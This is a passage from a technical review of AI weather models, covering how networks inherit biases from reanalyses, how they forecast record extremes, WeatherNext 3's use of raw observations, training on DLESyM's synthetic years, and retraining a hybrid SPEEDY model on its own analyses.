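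Gupta and colleagues found that GenCast's near-surface temperatures had about as much fine detail as ERA5 at every forecast time. Most of the other networks had too little at scales below 300–400 km. *HealDA* reports that GenCast beats the European centre's ensemble of simulations, so the extra detail did not make it inaccurate. But ERA5 itself smooths over mountains and coastlines.

### Forecasts that resemble an earlier climate

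Probabilistic training doesn't make the training data newer. At a lead time of nine days, the cold bias that Landsberg found averaged 0.91 °C in the hottest tenth of FourCastNet's forecasts and 0.34 °C in the hottest tenth of Pangu's. The coldest tenth of each had almost no cold bias. Repeating the temperatures from nine days earlier gave a more up-to-date average climate than either network did.

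Landsberg measured these errors against ERA5, so the networks didn't copy them from ERA5. The more likely cause is the age of the training examples, which came on average from about 25 years before the test period. Some of the difference may come from the starting states, since the forecasts began from American analyses and the networks had trained on European ones. ACE2, a successor to ACE that trained on ERA5, receives the carbon dioxide level as an input but was still 0.35 °C too cold over land in the northern winters of 1996–2010.

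Lam and colleagues trained four versions of GraphCast on data ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020 and tested them all on 2021. The versions trained on more recent data were generally more accurate, though the team says it does not fully understand why.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested networks on weather more extreme than anything in their training years. For each grid point and calendar month, they found the extremes in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 and counted any value beyond them in 2020 as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Most of these come from the same events at neighbouring points or successive times, so the number of independent tests is much smaller.

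Across all weather, GraphCast and another emulator, Fuxi, forecast temperature better than HRES at most forecast times. But HRES forecast the records better than every network at nearly all forecast times, most clearly in the first few days. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the networks behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling". The results for 2018 were similar.

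But squared-error training would produce something similar in a network with no ceiling. Suppose the old record is 38 °C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 35, 37 or 39 °C. The best forecast under squared error is 37 °C, which is 2 °C too cold on the third of days that break the record. If only those days were scored, someone who predicted 39 °C every day would get a perfect score.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared ensembles with ensembles. It used forecasts for 2022 from the European centre, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, and scored the probability that each gave to a record. The Brier score it used is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record is broken, 0 if not), so it penalizes false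 alarms as well as misses. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the European ensemble's and GenCast's was 21% better.

The European ensemble also missed more records entirely, with 39–45% of record temperatures above all of its forecasts, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Much of this was because its forecasts were too close together, and a standard statistical correction lowered the share to 9–16%. The corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than either network.

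Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which returns to single forecasts and counts both kinds of mistake. The table covers forecasts of record heat over land in 2022, made one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Records missed | False alarms, as a share of predicted records | Predicted records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|
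| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES catches more heat records partly because it predicts 50% more records than occur. It generally scores best when only record days are counted. When false alarms are also counted, all three networks score better than HRES at longer forecast times, but that score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. Biegert and colleagues also estimated how much a user could learn from each model after correcting for the model's tendency to predict too many or too few records. The models were roughly equal on that measure, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier paper from part of the same group, used a similar correction and found GraphCast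 and Fuxi the most informative in most settings.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They also scored only the cases in which the forecast itself predicted a record, and HRES scored better there too. So the single-forecast networks do have a weakness, and anyone using one for heat warnings without correcting it would miss most records. For heat, though, the ensemble results make it unlikely that networks are strictly limited to past values. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind, and they do not rule out limits to how far networks can extrapolate.

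### The choice of analysis can change the winner

The same study contains some of the clearest evidence that networks inherit the biases of their analyses. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat and the HRES analyses had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both, even though both datasets came from the same forecasting centre.

When Wessel and colleagues scored all the forecasts against HRES analyses, the operational networks, which had been trained partly on those analyses, clearly beat the European ensemble. Their lead shrank against ERA5 and disappeared for records at midnight Greenwich time. In a test on 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 had the best results against ERA5 and the worst against the HRES analyses. The HRES analyses contain detail over mountains that ERA5 smooths out, so a network that had learned this detail was penalized for it when scored against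 ERA5.

Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both sets of analyses use station data. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the European ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. The networks therefore do have an advantage on record heat, but it is smaller than the HRES analyses suggest. Each network still missed about half of the station records in every member of its ensemble.

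Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap in India, where the AI systems' errors were 15–45% larger against observations from 458 stations than against ERA5. Part of that gap comes from a difference in scale rather than inherited bias, since a thermometer measures one spot and a forecast describes an area many kilometres wide.

### A network that removed errors from its starting state

If networks inherit the faults of the analyses they train on, better analyses should produce more accurate networks. Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* with Nested-EAGLE, a global network with a finer grid over the United States. Within the finer grid, it trained on analyses from HRRR, the US weather agency's regional system, and elsewhere on analyses from GFS, the agency's global system. HRRR takes in observations every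 hour and uses more American weather stations than GFS, and its analyses were 30–48% more accurate near the ground. A second network, nearly identical in design, trained on GFS analyses alone.

Nested-EAGLE's 90-hour temperature forecast was about as accurate as the GFS-only network's 24-hour forecast when both were compared with instrument measurements in the United States. This advantage could have come from the training or from a better starting state, so Smith and colleagues swapped the starting states. They ran 293 forecasts spread over a year.

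When Nested-EAGLE started from GFS, it began with the full GFS error. Within one six-hour step, its wind forecasts were as accurate as those started from HRRR. Temperature forecasts took somewhat longer to catch up, and by 30 hours the only notable differences were in high terrain, where switching from HRRR to GFS had also changed the map of ground elevation. The network received no observations during these forecasts, so the correction must have come from what it learned in training.

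In the opposite swap, the GFS-only network was given the better HRRR starting state and lost the advantage almost immediately. Smith and colleagues conclude that Nested-EAGLE learned to remove GFS's errors. Together, the two swaps suggest more generally that each network quickly turns its starting state into the kind of state it trained on. This helps when the training analyses are better than the starting state and does harm when they are worse.

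The improvement was also limited to the area covered by the HRRR data. Over Europe, where Nested-EAGLE had trained on GFS, it did no better than the GFS-only network. Even within the United States, it predicted rainfall amounts less accurately than HRRR's own forecasts, because it trained on squared error and blurred the heaviest rain.

### Raw observations in WeatherNext 3

HRRR's analyses still come from a weather simulator. WeatherNext 3, which Google released in September 2026, adds observations that have not passed through one. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *WeatherNext 3*: forecasts inherit the biases of analyses, and the latest published global analysis is always 6 to 12 hours out of date.

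The model still starts from two analyses six hours apart. Its new input is hourly images from geostationary satellites in 11 visible and infrared channels, which are about an hour old when they arrive. It also learns to predict the next images, which lets it carry the satellite information forward through a rollout. Its training targets include satellite-based rainfall estimates, temperature and humidity readings from weather stations, ships and buoys, and the positions and strengths of tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 2 already used the cyclone data.

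Stations are hard to train on because they are few and unevenly spread. Rasp and colleagues first train the main network on complete maps, then freeze it and train a small second network, the station head. Its inputs are the main network's internal description of the weather at a station's location, the station's elevation, whether it is on land or at sea, and the time. They compute the training error only for the places and hours with a reading. After training, the station head can make predictions for any point on Earth, since elevation and coastlines are known everywhere.

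This worked poorly at first in places with few instruments, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Rasp and colleagues responded by adding 2,000 "pseudo-stations" an hour at random locations, with values from ERA5 or HRES. This greatly reduced the biases without worsening results at real stations held out of training. They also discarded training readings that differed from ERA5 by more than 5 °C. Training therefore still depends on the simulator, both to fill the gaps between stations and to screen measurements.

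WeatherNext 3 trains on two rainfall datasets. One is IMERG, a widely used NASA product. The other, PARDIG, is the output of a separate neural network trained to reproduce rainfall measurements from a satellite radar. The radar covers only a narrow strip at a time, so the network fills in the rest of the world from other satellite images and analyses. When checked against American ground radar, the forecasts trained on PARDIG were better than those trained on IMERG. Generated data can evidently be a good training target when it is based on real measurements.

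The table lists the largest gains, which mostly come early in the forecast. Except for the satellite images, the gains are reductions in error (CRPS) relative to WeatherNext 2 and the European ensemble.

| Source of observations | Measured gain |
|---|---|
| Hourly satellite images | Rain forecasts as good as those from six-hourly starts, 2–3 hours further ahead |
| Stations, ships and buoys | Temperature error at unseen stations up to 30% below WeatherNext 2 and 40% below the European ensemble |
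| Satellite-based rainfall estimates | Rainfall error up to 60% lower against IMERG, 30% against US ground radar and 10% against rain gauges |

The satellite result is the easiest to interpret, because Rasp and colleagues compared forecasts from the same model started every hour and every six hours. Hourly starts use information that is about three hours more recent on average, and the forecasts gain nearly that much lead time. In this test, the satellite images helped by providing more recent information. They may also have improved humidity forecasts at higher levels, but no experiment separates that effect from the effects of a larger network and more training data.

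For stations, the fairest comparison is between WeatherNext 3's station head and the same model's ordinary temperature map. The station head was substantially more accurate, and since the main network was frozen, the gain came from station readings and local geography. The 40% lead over the European ensemble is weaker evidence, because the ensemble had only a simple adjustment for elevation, while forecasters have corrected simulators toward station readings since the 1970s. In Wessel and colleagues' test, a standard correction improved the ensemble's three-day temperature score by 14%, measured against HRES analyses.

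The measured improvement in rainfall forecasts depends heavily on the reference data. IMERG was a training target, so the 60% improvement against it partly reflects how well the model learned that product. The 30% improvement against ground radar and the 10% against rain gauges are better guides to how much real rain forecasts improved, because neither source was a training target.

None of these observations replaced the analyses. Station readings made temperature and humidity more accurate near the ground, but because the main network was frozen, it could not learn from them about the rest of the atmosphere. Where stations are scarce, the station head has few readings to correct it. In Antarctica, even its median forecasts jump every six hours, when the model starts a new step.

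## An AI weather model trained on 11,000 years of another model's output

WeatherNext 3 improved on its predecessor partly by using observations that had never passed through a simulator. Martin and colleagues did nearly the opposite, adding training data that contained no new observations. They ran an AI weather model trained on ERA5 for thousands of simulated years and used the output to train their single-step network for forecasts four weeks ahead. The paper first appeared in December 2025, but a revised version from 2026 is more informative because it adds several controls and reports results less favorable to the network.

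### How the teacher produced the data

The teacher model, DLESyM (Deep Learning Earth System Model), consists of one network for the atmosphere and one for the ocean surface. Cresswell-Clay, Liu and colleagues describe it in *A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation* (2024). The atmosphere network advances 12 hours at a time and the ocean network four days at a time, and each uses the other's latest output. The developers trained the networks separately, on ERA5 and on satellite measurements of the heat that the Earth radiates to space. Training scored errors over only one day for the atmosphere and eight days for the ocean, so it did not reward a realistic climate decades later. Yet when the two networks ran together for 1,000 simulated years, the seasons kept repeating properly and the average temperature hardly drifted. In a separate 100-year run, the western Pacific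 produced about as many tropical cyclones a year as it does in ERA5.

DLESyM simulates 1,000 years in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, while a conventional climate model with similar resolution takes about 90 days on 1,280 processors.

Martin and colleagues started 200 90-year runs from dates between 2008 and 2016. This took four hours on 96 graphics processors and produced 18,000 simulated years, of which they kept about 15,000. The rest came from runs that became unstable before they finished. The paper reports that about 14% of the runs were unstable, but its appendix lists 162 stable runs, which would make the share 19%. The instability seems to come from the copies of the networks they used, which other developers had retrained without outgoing heat as a variable. The original copies remained stable over 100 years from the same starting dates.

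Discarding the unstable runs is a crude form of quality control, because it removes simulations that break down but keeps stable ones whose storms are always slightly too weak.

Three quarters of the remaining years, about 11,000, were used for training and the rest for testing. The student is a diffusion model, like GenCast, with 149 million weights. It receives average weather maps for four successive days and the time of year, and generates one possible average for days 25–31. A forecast consists of 32 of these possible averages.

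### 11,000 years compared with 40

Martin and colleagues first tested the student only on output from its teacher, DLESyM. They treated a DLESyM run that was not in the student's training data as the real atmosphere, and had the student forecast it. For temperature four weeks ahead, a student trained on 11,000 years had a CRPS 14% lower than the same network trained on 40 years, roughly the length of the ERA5 record.

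The 40-year student did worse because it overfitted, meaning that it memorized its examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. Overfitting began after about a million training samples, when the network had trained on each of its 14,600 days nearly 70 times. The 11,000-year student trained on ten million samples drawn from four million days, so each day was used only two or three times, and it showed no signs of overfitting.

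Even with the 14% gain, the 11,000-year student beats the standard baseline for long-range forecasts by only 1–2%, if we average the published scores for land and ocean by area. This baseline, a climatological ensemble, takes the weather at the same time of year in each of 20 earlier years and treats these as 20 equally likely forecasts. It uses no information about the current weather. The 40-year student must therefore have been roughly 15% worse than the baseline. The extra data mostly stopped the network from making confident forecasts based on patterns that weren't there.

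The improvement also slowed as the data grew. Language models tend to improve by a steady proportion each time their training data is multiplied by the same factor, but this student did not. Martin and colleagues suggest that the additional simulated data may have contained no new situations, or that the network, whose size they kept fixed, may have been too small to learn more.

A longer simulation is also more varied, so it is hard to tell whether the amount or the variety of data matters more. The revised version adds a control in which the student trains on 40 years drawn at random from the whole simulation, which increases the variety while keeping the amount fixed. For example, El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather around the world, recurs about every four years in DLESyM. Forty consecutive years would contain about ten cycles, while 40 years scattered across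 many runs could contain pieces of 40 unrelated ones. Any gain over an ordinary 40-year record must come from variety, and any remaining gap between the random 40 years and the full 11,000 must come from having too few examples. With the control included, the paper still concludes that skill improves as the volume of synthetic data grows.

But more data only helps here if the new examples differ from the old ones. The overfitted student had processed plenty of data by the time it began to get worse, but nearly all of it was repeated.

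### Why the student beat its teacher at seven days

Martin and colleagues trained another student to forecast a single day one week ahead. They gave it and the teacher the same slightly wrong starting states and compared their forecasts of the height of a pressure surface about five kilometres up. They made the starting errors large enough that the teacher's seven-day forecast was about as wrong as a real one from HRES, which is off by around 53 metres. Because small errors grow too slowly in DLESyM, the starting errors had to be about three times HRES's own error at six hours.

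From these imperfect starts, the student's average forecast was more accurate than the teacher's, even when the teacher ran an ensemble. From a perfect start, the teacher had no error. The "real" atmosphere in this test was a DLESyM run, and DLESyM always produces the same output from the same state, so the teacher repeated the run exactly. The student still had an error because it produces a range of outcomes from any start. Its error was only about 2.5 metres larger from imperfect starts than from perfect ones.

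Suppose the starting map puts a storm 100 km too far east. The teacher simulates exactly what a storm in that position would do. Its ensemble varies that position slightly, so the forecasts are still centred on the wrong place. The student's forecasts cover a wider range of outcomes, and their average is less tied to any one of them. The same hedging lowered the squared error in the example of the storm and the two towns. The student's inputs may also help, because they are four-day averages and the artificial starting errors lost most of their correlation after about two days, so some of the error would have cancelled.

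The student therefore exceeded its teacher in the strict sense by handling uncertainty better, though it had no more information about this atmosphere than the teacher did. Martin and colleagues note that the teacher could gain a similar advantage from an ensemble of differently trained copies, but they did not test this.

At four and twelve weeks, the student's CRPS was 3–7% worse than that of the teacher's ensemble, but little skill was possible that far ahead. Four weeks ahead over land, the CRPS was 1.15 °C for the teacher, 1.16 °C for the climatological ensemble and 1.18 °C for the student. If even a perfect model of an atmosphere can hardly beat past weather as a guide, a student of that model has almost no room to do so. Tropical oceans change slowly and are easier to forecast. The student scored 0.19 °C there, close to the teacher's 0.18 °C and clearly better than the climatological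 ensemble's 0.22 °C.

### Forecasting the real atmosphere

DLESyM's climate differs somewhat from the real one, so the student needed real data before it could forecast real weather. Martin and colleagues first shifted the ERA5 data by the average difference between the two climates. Then they fine-tuned the student, continuing its training on a smaller set of new data, ERA5 from 1980 to 2016. They froze many of the weights and used small adjustments to avoid overfitting the short record. After that, they measured the student's average error in forecasts for the previous 20 years and subtracted it from each new forecast. The method therefore uses ERA5 at every stage, from training the teacher to correcting the student's output.

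The test compared temperature forecasts four weeks ahead with ERA5 for 2018–2022. The table shows each system's improvement in CRPS over a climatological ensemble based on the past 20 years, so a negative number means the system did worse than that ensemble. The European ensemble, here with 50 forecasts, received the same correction for average error.

| Forecast | Land | Ocean | Tropical ocean |
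|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | −0.7% | 10.9% | 24.0% |
| Network trained on ERA5 alone | −6.8% | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| Network trained on synthetic years, then ERA5 | −2.9% | 6.1% | 17.8% |
| Linear student, synthetic years alone | −0.2% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Linear student, ERA5 alone | 2.2% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| Linear student, both | 2.5% | 7.4% | 15.3% |

Training on the synthetic years improved the network's score by about four percentage points over land and three over the ocean, compared with an identical network trained on ERA5 alone. The two networks scored nearly the same over tropical oceans, where forecasts are most skilful. The synthetic data helped most where little can be predicted and a network is most likely to overfit.

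The December 2025 version made the student look closer to the European ensemble because it gave one global average, in which the student was almost as good and both were significantly better than climatology. The revised version splits that average and shows that all of this skill comes from the oceans, where the European ensemble is considerably better than the student. Over land, neither system beats climatology. The revised version also uses a stricter statistical test, which accounts for the tendency of forecasts started a few days apart to succeed or fail together.

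The correction for average error strongly affects these comparisons. Without it, the network trained on ERA5 alone was 122% worse than climatology over the ocean and the fine-tuned student was 1% worse, while the European ensemble was still 7% better. The synthetic years gave the student a much steadier average climate, but it beat climatology only after its average error was corrected against real data.

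A similar experiment with a physics-based teacher also found a modest benefit. *SimCast-S2S* (Dang and Mamalakis, 2026) trained a diffusion model to forecast rainfall three to four weeks ahead, using 28 runs of a conventional climate simulator and then ERA5. Its average error was 1.30 in the paper's units, compared with 1.37 for training on ERA5 alone and 1.32 for training on the simulations alone. The European ensemble also scored 1.32. These differences are small compared with the variation between forecasts, about 0.06. The benefit also depended on the network. For the smallest one tested, adding the simulations to ERA5 raised the error from 1.34 to 1.38. A small network overfits less, so it has less to gain from extra data and can still pick up the simulator's errors.

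Forecasters can also reach this range without synthetic data. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes the European centre's model of the same name, which was trained on ERA5 and the centre's operational analyses and forecasts one day at a time. The model matches the centre's physics-based ensemble in overall skill from the second to the sixth week. Both have little skill left by the sixth week, so any method may have little room to improve there. Given these results, the single-step student has not yet shown an advantage over a well-designed multi-step model.

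### A training method that gained nothing from 11,000 years

Before settling on the diffusion model, Martin and colleagues tried a student that predicted the probability of each of five temperature ranges, all equally common in the past. An untrained network that gives every range 20% matches climatology, and it is hard to do much better four weeks ahead. The student learned very little from the 11,000 years. A version trained only on ERA5 did better, even at forecasting DLESyM's simulated weather. Fine-tuning the first student on ERA5 only brought it level with the ERA5-only version.

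The researchers think the first kind of student didn't benefit because its training signal was too weak to get it started. A diffusion model has to restore complete weather maps from noise, which teaches it what weather looks like even when the forecast itself is nearly hopeless. In trials the researchers describe as informal, the first kind of student did improve when it was trained on seven-day forecasts before four-week ones, which supports this explanation. Still, both students had the same synthetic data and task, and only the diffusion model benefited.

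### Mixing real and synthetic data in a linear student

The best student in the table is also the simplest. It describes the temperature and other variables around the world as a sum of $K$ fixed patterns. One pattern might have a warm eastern Pacific and a cool western Pacific, for instance. If the list $x$ holds the strength of each pattern now, the forecast for four weeks ahead is

$$\hat{y} = Gx,$$

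where $G$ is a table of $K \times K$ numbers that says how much each pattern now contributes to each pattern later. The best $G$ for a given record, in the sense of mean squared error, is

$$G = C_{\text{lag}}\,C_0^{-1}.$$

Here $C_0$ measures how the patterns vary together at the same time, and $C_{\text{lag}}$ measures how they vary with the patterns four weeks later. Both are averages over the whole record.

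Using more patterns can capture more of the predictable weather, but it also requires estimating more entries in $G$. With 50 patterns $G$ has 2,500 entries, and with 350 it has 122,500. The 37 years of ERA5 used for training contain only about 1,900 separate weeks. The ERA5-only student did best with 50 patterns. With many more, it fitted chance features of the training years and underestimated its errors on new data.

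The mixed student combines the averages from the two sources before it computes $G$:

$$C = w_{\text{real}}\,C_{\text{ERA5}} + w_{\text{syn}}\,C_{\text{DLESyM}}$$

It does this for both $C_0$ and $C_{\text{lag}}$. A single mixing weight, α, between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two sources. The best setting was α = 0.31 with 350 patterns, seven times as many as the student could use with ERA5 alone. At that α, the real and the synthetic data both had substantial weight.

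The weight α regularizes the fit by pulling the estimates from the short ERA5 record toward those from the simulation, which is about 300 times as long. This limits how closely $G$ can follow chance features of the ERA5 record. The weight is not the share of the training data that came from one source, because each $C$ is an average and its size does not depend on how many years went into it.

A simplified case shows why the best balance need not depend on the amount of synthetic data. Suppose both sources estimate the same number. The real record is right on average but has a typical sampling error $\sigma$, because it is short. The simulation is so long that it has no sampling error, but it has a bias $b$. If the simulation gets weight $w$ and the real record gets the rest, the mean squared error is $w^2b^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma^2$, which is smallest at

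$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + b^2}.$$

This has the same form as the weight K in data assimilation, with the short record as the first guess and the biased simulation as the observation. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.1, the best weight for the simulation is 0.8, and the typical error of the mixture is about 0.09, lower than that of either source. A better teacher, with a smaller $b$, would reduce this error, but doubling the length of the simulation would not.

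The results fit this account. A linear student trained only on the synthetic years had almost no skill over the ocean (0.4%). Training only on ERA5 gave 2.8%, and training on both gave 7.4%, more than the two separate gains combined. The student trained on both also outscored the fine-tuned network over both land and ocean, although the network has more than a thousand times as many adjustable numbers. However, the network did better over tropical oceans, and the linear students' small average gains over land were not statistically significant.

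### Can a model create information?

There is a natural objection to all of this. DLESyM learned what it knows from historical data, so its simulated years can't contain anything about the real atmosphere that was not already in that data or in the design of its networks. Information theory has a precise version of this point, called the data processing inequality:

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

Here $W$ is the real atmosphere, $X$ is the historical data and $Y$ is the simulated years. A computer produced $Y$ from $X$, so by the inequality $Y$ can't contain more information about $W$ than $X$ does, however many years are simulated.

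Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the inequality is a poor guide to what a network can learn, because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. Such a learner would work out every consequence of the data for itself, but a real network can't, so it can benefit when another program has already worked some of them out.

A small example shows what a rollout adds. Suppose the tropical Pacific is always either warm or cool, and that it stays in the same state from one week to the next with a probability of 95%. A 40-year record contains about 2,080 weekly transitions, which is enough to estimate that 95% quite well. It contains only about 170 separate 12-week periods, so a direct estimate of what happens over 12 weeks is much less certain. But if next week depends only on this week, the weekly figure determines the answer. The probability that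 the Pacific is in the same state 12 weeks later is

$$\frac{1 + (2 \times 0.95 - 1)^{12}}{2} \approx 0.64.$$

Someone who doesn't know the formula could simulate thousands of 12-week periods from the weekly rule and count the outcomes. The record has many examples of single weeks but few of 12-week periods, and the simulations turn knowledge about single weeks into training examples for a 12-week forecast. They add no information about the Pacific. DLESyM does the same on a much larger scale. It learned from thousands of short transitions in ERA5, and the student learns from its rollouts where long chains of those transitions lead. The student has to forecast in one step, so it could not have learned this from the short transitions itself.

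Finzi and colleagues tested the general idea with a row of cells that are either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the current states of that cell and its two neighbours. Under one such rule, small patterns travel along the row and collide. A network with enough computing power could learn the short rule and apply it repeatedly. A network that had to predict a distant state in one pass, without enough computing power to imitate every step, appeared to learn the travelling patterns and the results of their collisions instead, which follow from the rule but are not stated in it.

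Other rules gave the networks much less to learn. Under one, the cells soon repeated themselves and the network learned the pattern almost at once. Under another, the outcome looked so random that the network made no progress. Weather a month ahead is probably a mixture of unpredictable day-to-day storms and slow ocean changes that a network can predict. Finzi and colleagues also warn that having more structure to learn does not necessarily make data useful for a particular task. The simulated years can help with real forecasts only if DLESyM's long-term patterns resemble those of the real atmosphere and ocean.

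### The teacher's weak El Niño

In the Pacific example, suppose the teacher had learned a weekly probability of 93% instead of 95%. In its simulations, the chance of finding the same state after 12 weeks would then be 58% instead of 64%. A student trained on a hundred simulated years would learn roughly 58%, and one trained on a million would learn almost exactly 58%, but neither would learn the true figure of 64%.

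DLESyM has an error of this kind in the Pacific. Cresswell-Clay and colleagues found that its El Niño events recur about as often as real ones but are weaker. Its ocean network predicts only surface temperature, but real El Niño events also depend on heat stored below the surface and on the currents that move it. Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues write in *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026) that these omissions probably explain the weakness. The model is deliberately small. The version that trained the student has eight atmospheric variables, compared with roughly a hundred in leading weather networks. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, notes that DLESyM can't directly produce all the variables requested for the comparison.

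Fine-tuning on ERA5 could repair some of this, but its 37 years contain only about nine El Niño cycles. The evidence is mixed on how much harm the weakness did. Over tropical oceans, the synthetic years barely helped the network, and it stayed well behind the European ensemble, as one would expect if the teacher simulated El Niño poorly. But the synthetic years nearly doubled the linear student's gain in the same region. A simulation with a weak El Niño can still show correctly how a warm patch of ocean spreads and fades.

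Martin and colleagues expect the largest improvements to come from better teachers rather than longer simulations. Espinosa and colleagues, who include several of DLESyM's developers, have built a new ocean network that also predicts sea ice and conditions below the surface. They trained it on ERA5 and another reanalysis that covers the ocean, so the missing knowledge comes from a simulator constrained by observations. Given the actual winds and other atmospheric conditions, it realistically reproduced the change to El Niño in 2023. They have not yet coupled it to an atmosphere network, the setup in which DLESyM's El Niño was too weak.

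## A weather model retrained on analyses it helped to produce

DLESyM was used to train a student model in a single round, whereas Elliott and colleagues ran two rounds. They trained a model on analyses, used it to make new analyses of the same years, and then trained it again on those. Among experiments with a realistic global atmosphere, this is probably the closest to a model learning from its own output. Simulated observations corrected the model's forecasts in both rounds. Temperature analyses high in the atmosphere improved with each round, but one large error remained almost unchanged and another grew.

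### A simulator with a learned component

SPEEDY, the coarse simulator with quarter-hour steps, does part of the forecasting. The rest comes from reservoir computing, a method built on a large network with random internal connections that never change. Training sets only the weights that convert the network's internal state into a forecast. Elliott and colleagues divide the globe into 1,152 regions, each covering four neighbouring columns of grid points, and give every region its own network, or reservoir, with 6,000 nodes. The forecast for a region six hours ahead is

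$$v_{\text{hybrid}} = W_p\,v_{\text{SPEEDY}} + W_r\,r$$

where $v_{\text{SPEEDY}}$ lists SPEEDY's forecast values for the region, $r$ is the state of the reservoir, and $W_p$ and $W_r$ are tables of weights. There are about 800,000 weights per region. The forecast depends on them linearly, so a single regression finds the values that best fit the training analyses.

With $W_r$ set to zero, the hybrid can only rescale and recombine SPEEDY's own forecast. In earlier tests, that version was nearly as accurate as the full hybrid for up to five days, except for temperature, and then became unstable. The full hybrid kept a realistic climate for 70 simulated years.

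### Four experiments with 500 observing sites

Elliott and colleagues treat ERA5 as the true state of the atmosphere so that they can measure errors exactly. They then simulate measurements of it. Every six hours, 500 fixed sites, about 11% of the horizontal grid points, provide readings of wind, temperature and humidity at all eight levels, along with surface pressure. The readings have random errors, typically 1 °C for temperature and 1 hPa for pressure, that average out to zero. The network is sparse, but its sites are more evenly spread than real instruments, and its readings lack the systematic errors that real instruments often have.

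In the first experiment, SPEEDY alone supplies the first guesses for data assimilation. In the second, a hybrid trained on ERA5 from 1981 to 2009 supplies them. The experiments treat ERA5 as the truth, so this hybrid has perfect training data, which no forecasting centre could obtain.

The other two experiments use only SPEEDY and the observations from the 500 sites. SPEEDY assimilates the simulated observations for 1981–2009, and a first-generation hybrid trains on the resulting analyses. That hybrid then replaces SPEEDY and assimilates the same observations, and a second-generation hybrid trains on the new analyses. No new measurements are added between generations, so any further improvement has to come from making better use of the old ones.

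Elliott and colleagues tested all four models on 2011, with fresh observations from the same 500 sites. The table shows how much the analyses' error changed compared with SPEEDY alone, so negative numbers are improvements. The upper level is about 12 km up, and the lowest is a few hundred metres above the ground.

| Variable | Trained on ERA5 | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
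| Temperature, upper level | −35.3% | −17.9% | −19.9% |
| North–south wind, upper level | −21.8% | −12.0% | −13% |
| Temperature, middle level | −22.7% | −2.8% | −1.5% |
| Humidity, middle level | −15% | −4.2% | −7.3% |
| Temperature, lowest level | −46.3% | +2.4% | +13.5% |
| Humidity, lowest level | −48.5% | −0.1% | +8.3% |
| Surface pressure | −93% | +0.1% | +0.5% |

High in the atmosphere, the first-generation hybrid achieved about half of the ideal improvement, and retraining added a little more. SPEEDY's top levels are crude, so there was a lot to correct. Each training example pairs a SPEEDY forecast with an analysis that observations have brought closer to the truth, so the hybrid can learn the difference between them.

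Near the ground, the first round of retraining barely reduced average errors and the second increased them, but the results differed greatly between regions. Over the southern continents except Antarctica, the random part of the temperature error fell in both generations, while errors around the poles and over ice grew in both. Elliott and colleagues attribute this growth to the hybrid's crude treatment of the poles and to the reservoir's difficulty in correcting SPEEDY over ice, where even the ERA5-trained hybrid did poorly. Higher up, small new biases over the Himalayas, the Andes and Greenland also grew slightly with retraining. In most cases, the second round moved errors further in the same direction as the first.

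### An error of 17.5 hPa that the barometers did not remove

SPEEDY's grid points are about 300 km apart, so its mountains are too smooth. At low altitudes, surface pressure falls by about 12 hPa for every 100 metres the ground rises. If the model's ground is 300 metres too low, its surface pressure will be about 35 hPa too high, even if the simulation is otherwise perfect. Elliott and colleagues left this mismatch in place because real forecasting models have it too.

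SPEEDY's pressure analyses had a typical error of about 17.5 hPa, although all 500 sites had barometers accurate to about 1 hPa. The first- and second-generation hybrids had almost the same error. Only the hybrid trained on ERA5, which had the right pressures, did much better, with an error of 1.3 hPa.

The barometers had little influence because the assimilation scheme underestimated the error of the first guess. It estimates that error by running 40 forecasts from slightly different starting states and measuring how much they differ. All 40 have the same mountains, so they give nearly the same wrong pressure. Suppose they differ by only 0.5 hPa and the barometer error is 1 hPa. The observation's weight is then K = 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, so the first guess keeps 80% of the weight. If the scheme had used the first guess's real error of 17.5 hPa, K would have been above 0.99.

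The scheme can also change the first guess only by combining differences among the 40 forecasts. None of the forecasts has higher mountains, so no combination can fully represent the correction that the barometer readings imply. Because the next forecast uses the same mountains, it probably brings back much of any error the readings helped remove.

Dee's *Bias and data assimilation* calls schemes of this kind "bias-blind", because they are designed to correct only random errors. Giving the observations more weight would reduce the bias in the analysis but add more of their random error. Real reanalyses have the same weakness. In August 2002, the observations in ERA-40, an older ECMWF reanalysis, were still correcting the model by more than 1 °C on average in parts of the stratosphere, which would not happen if the errors were purely random.

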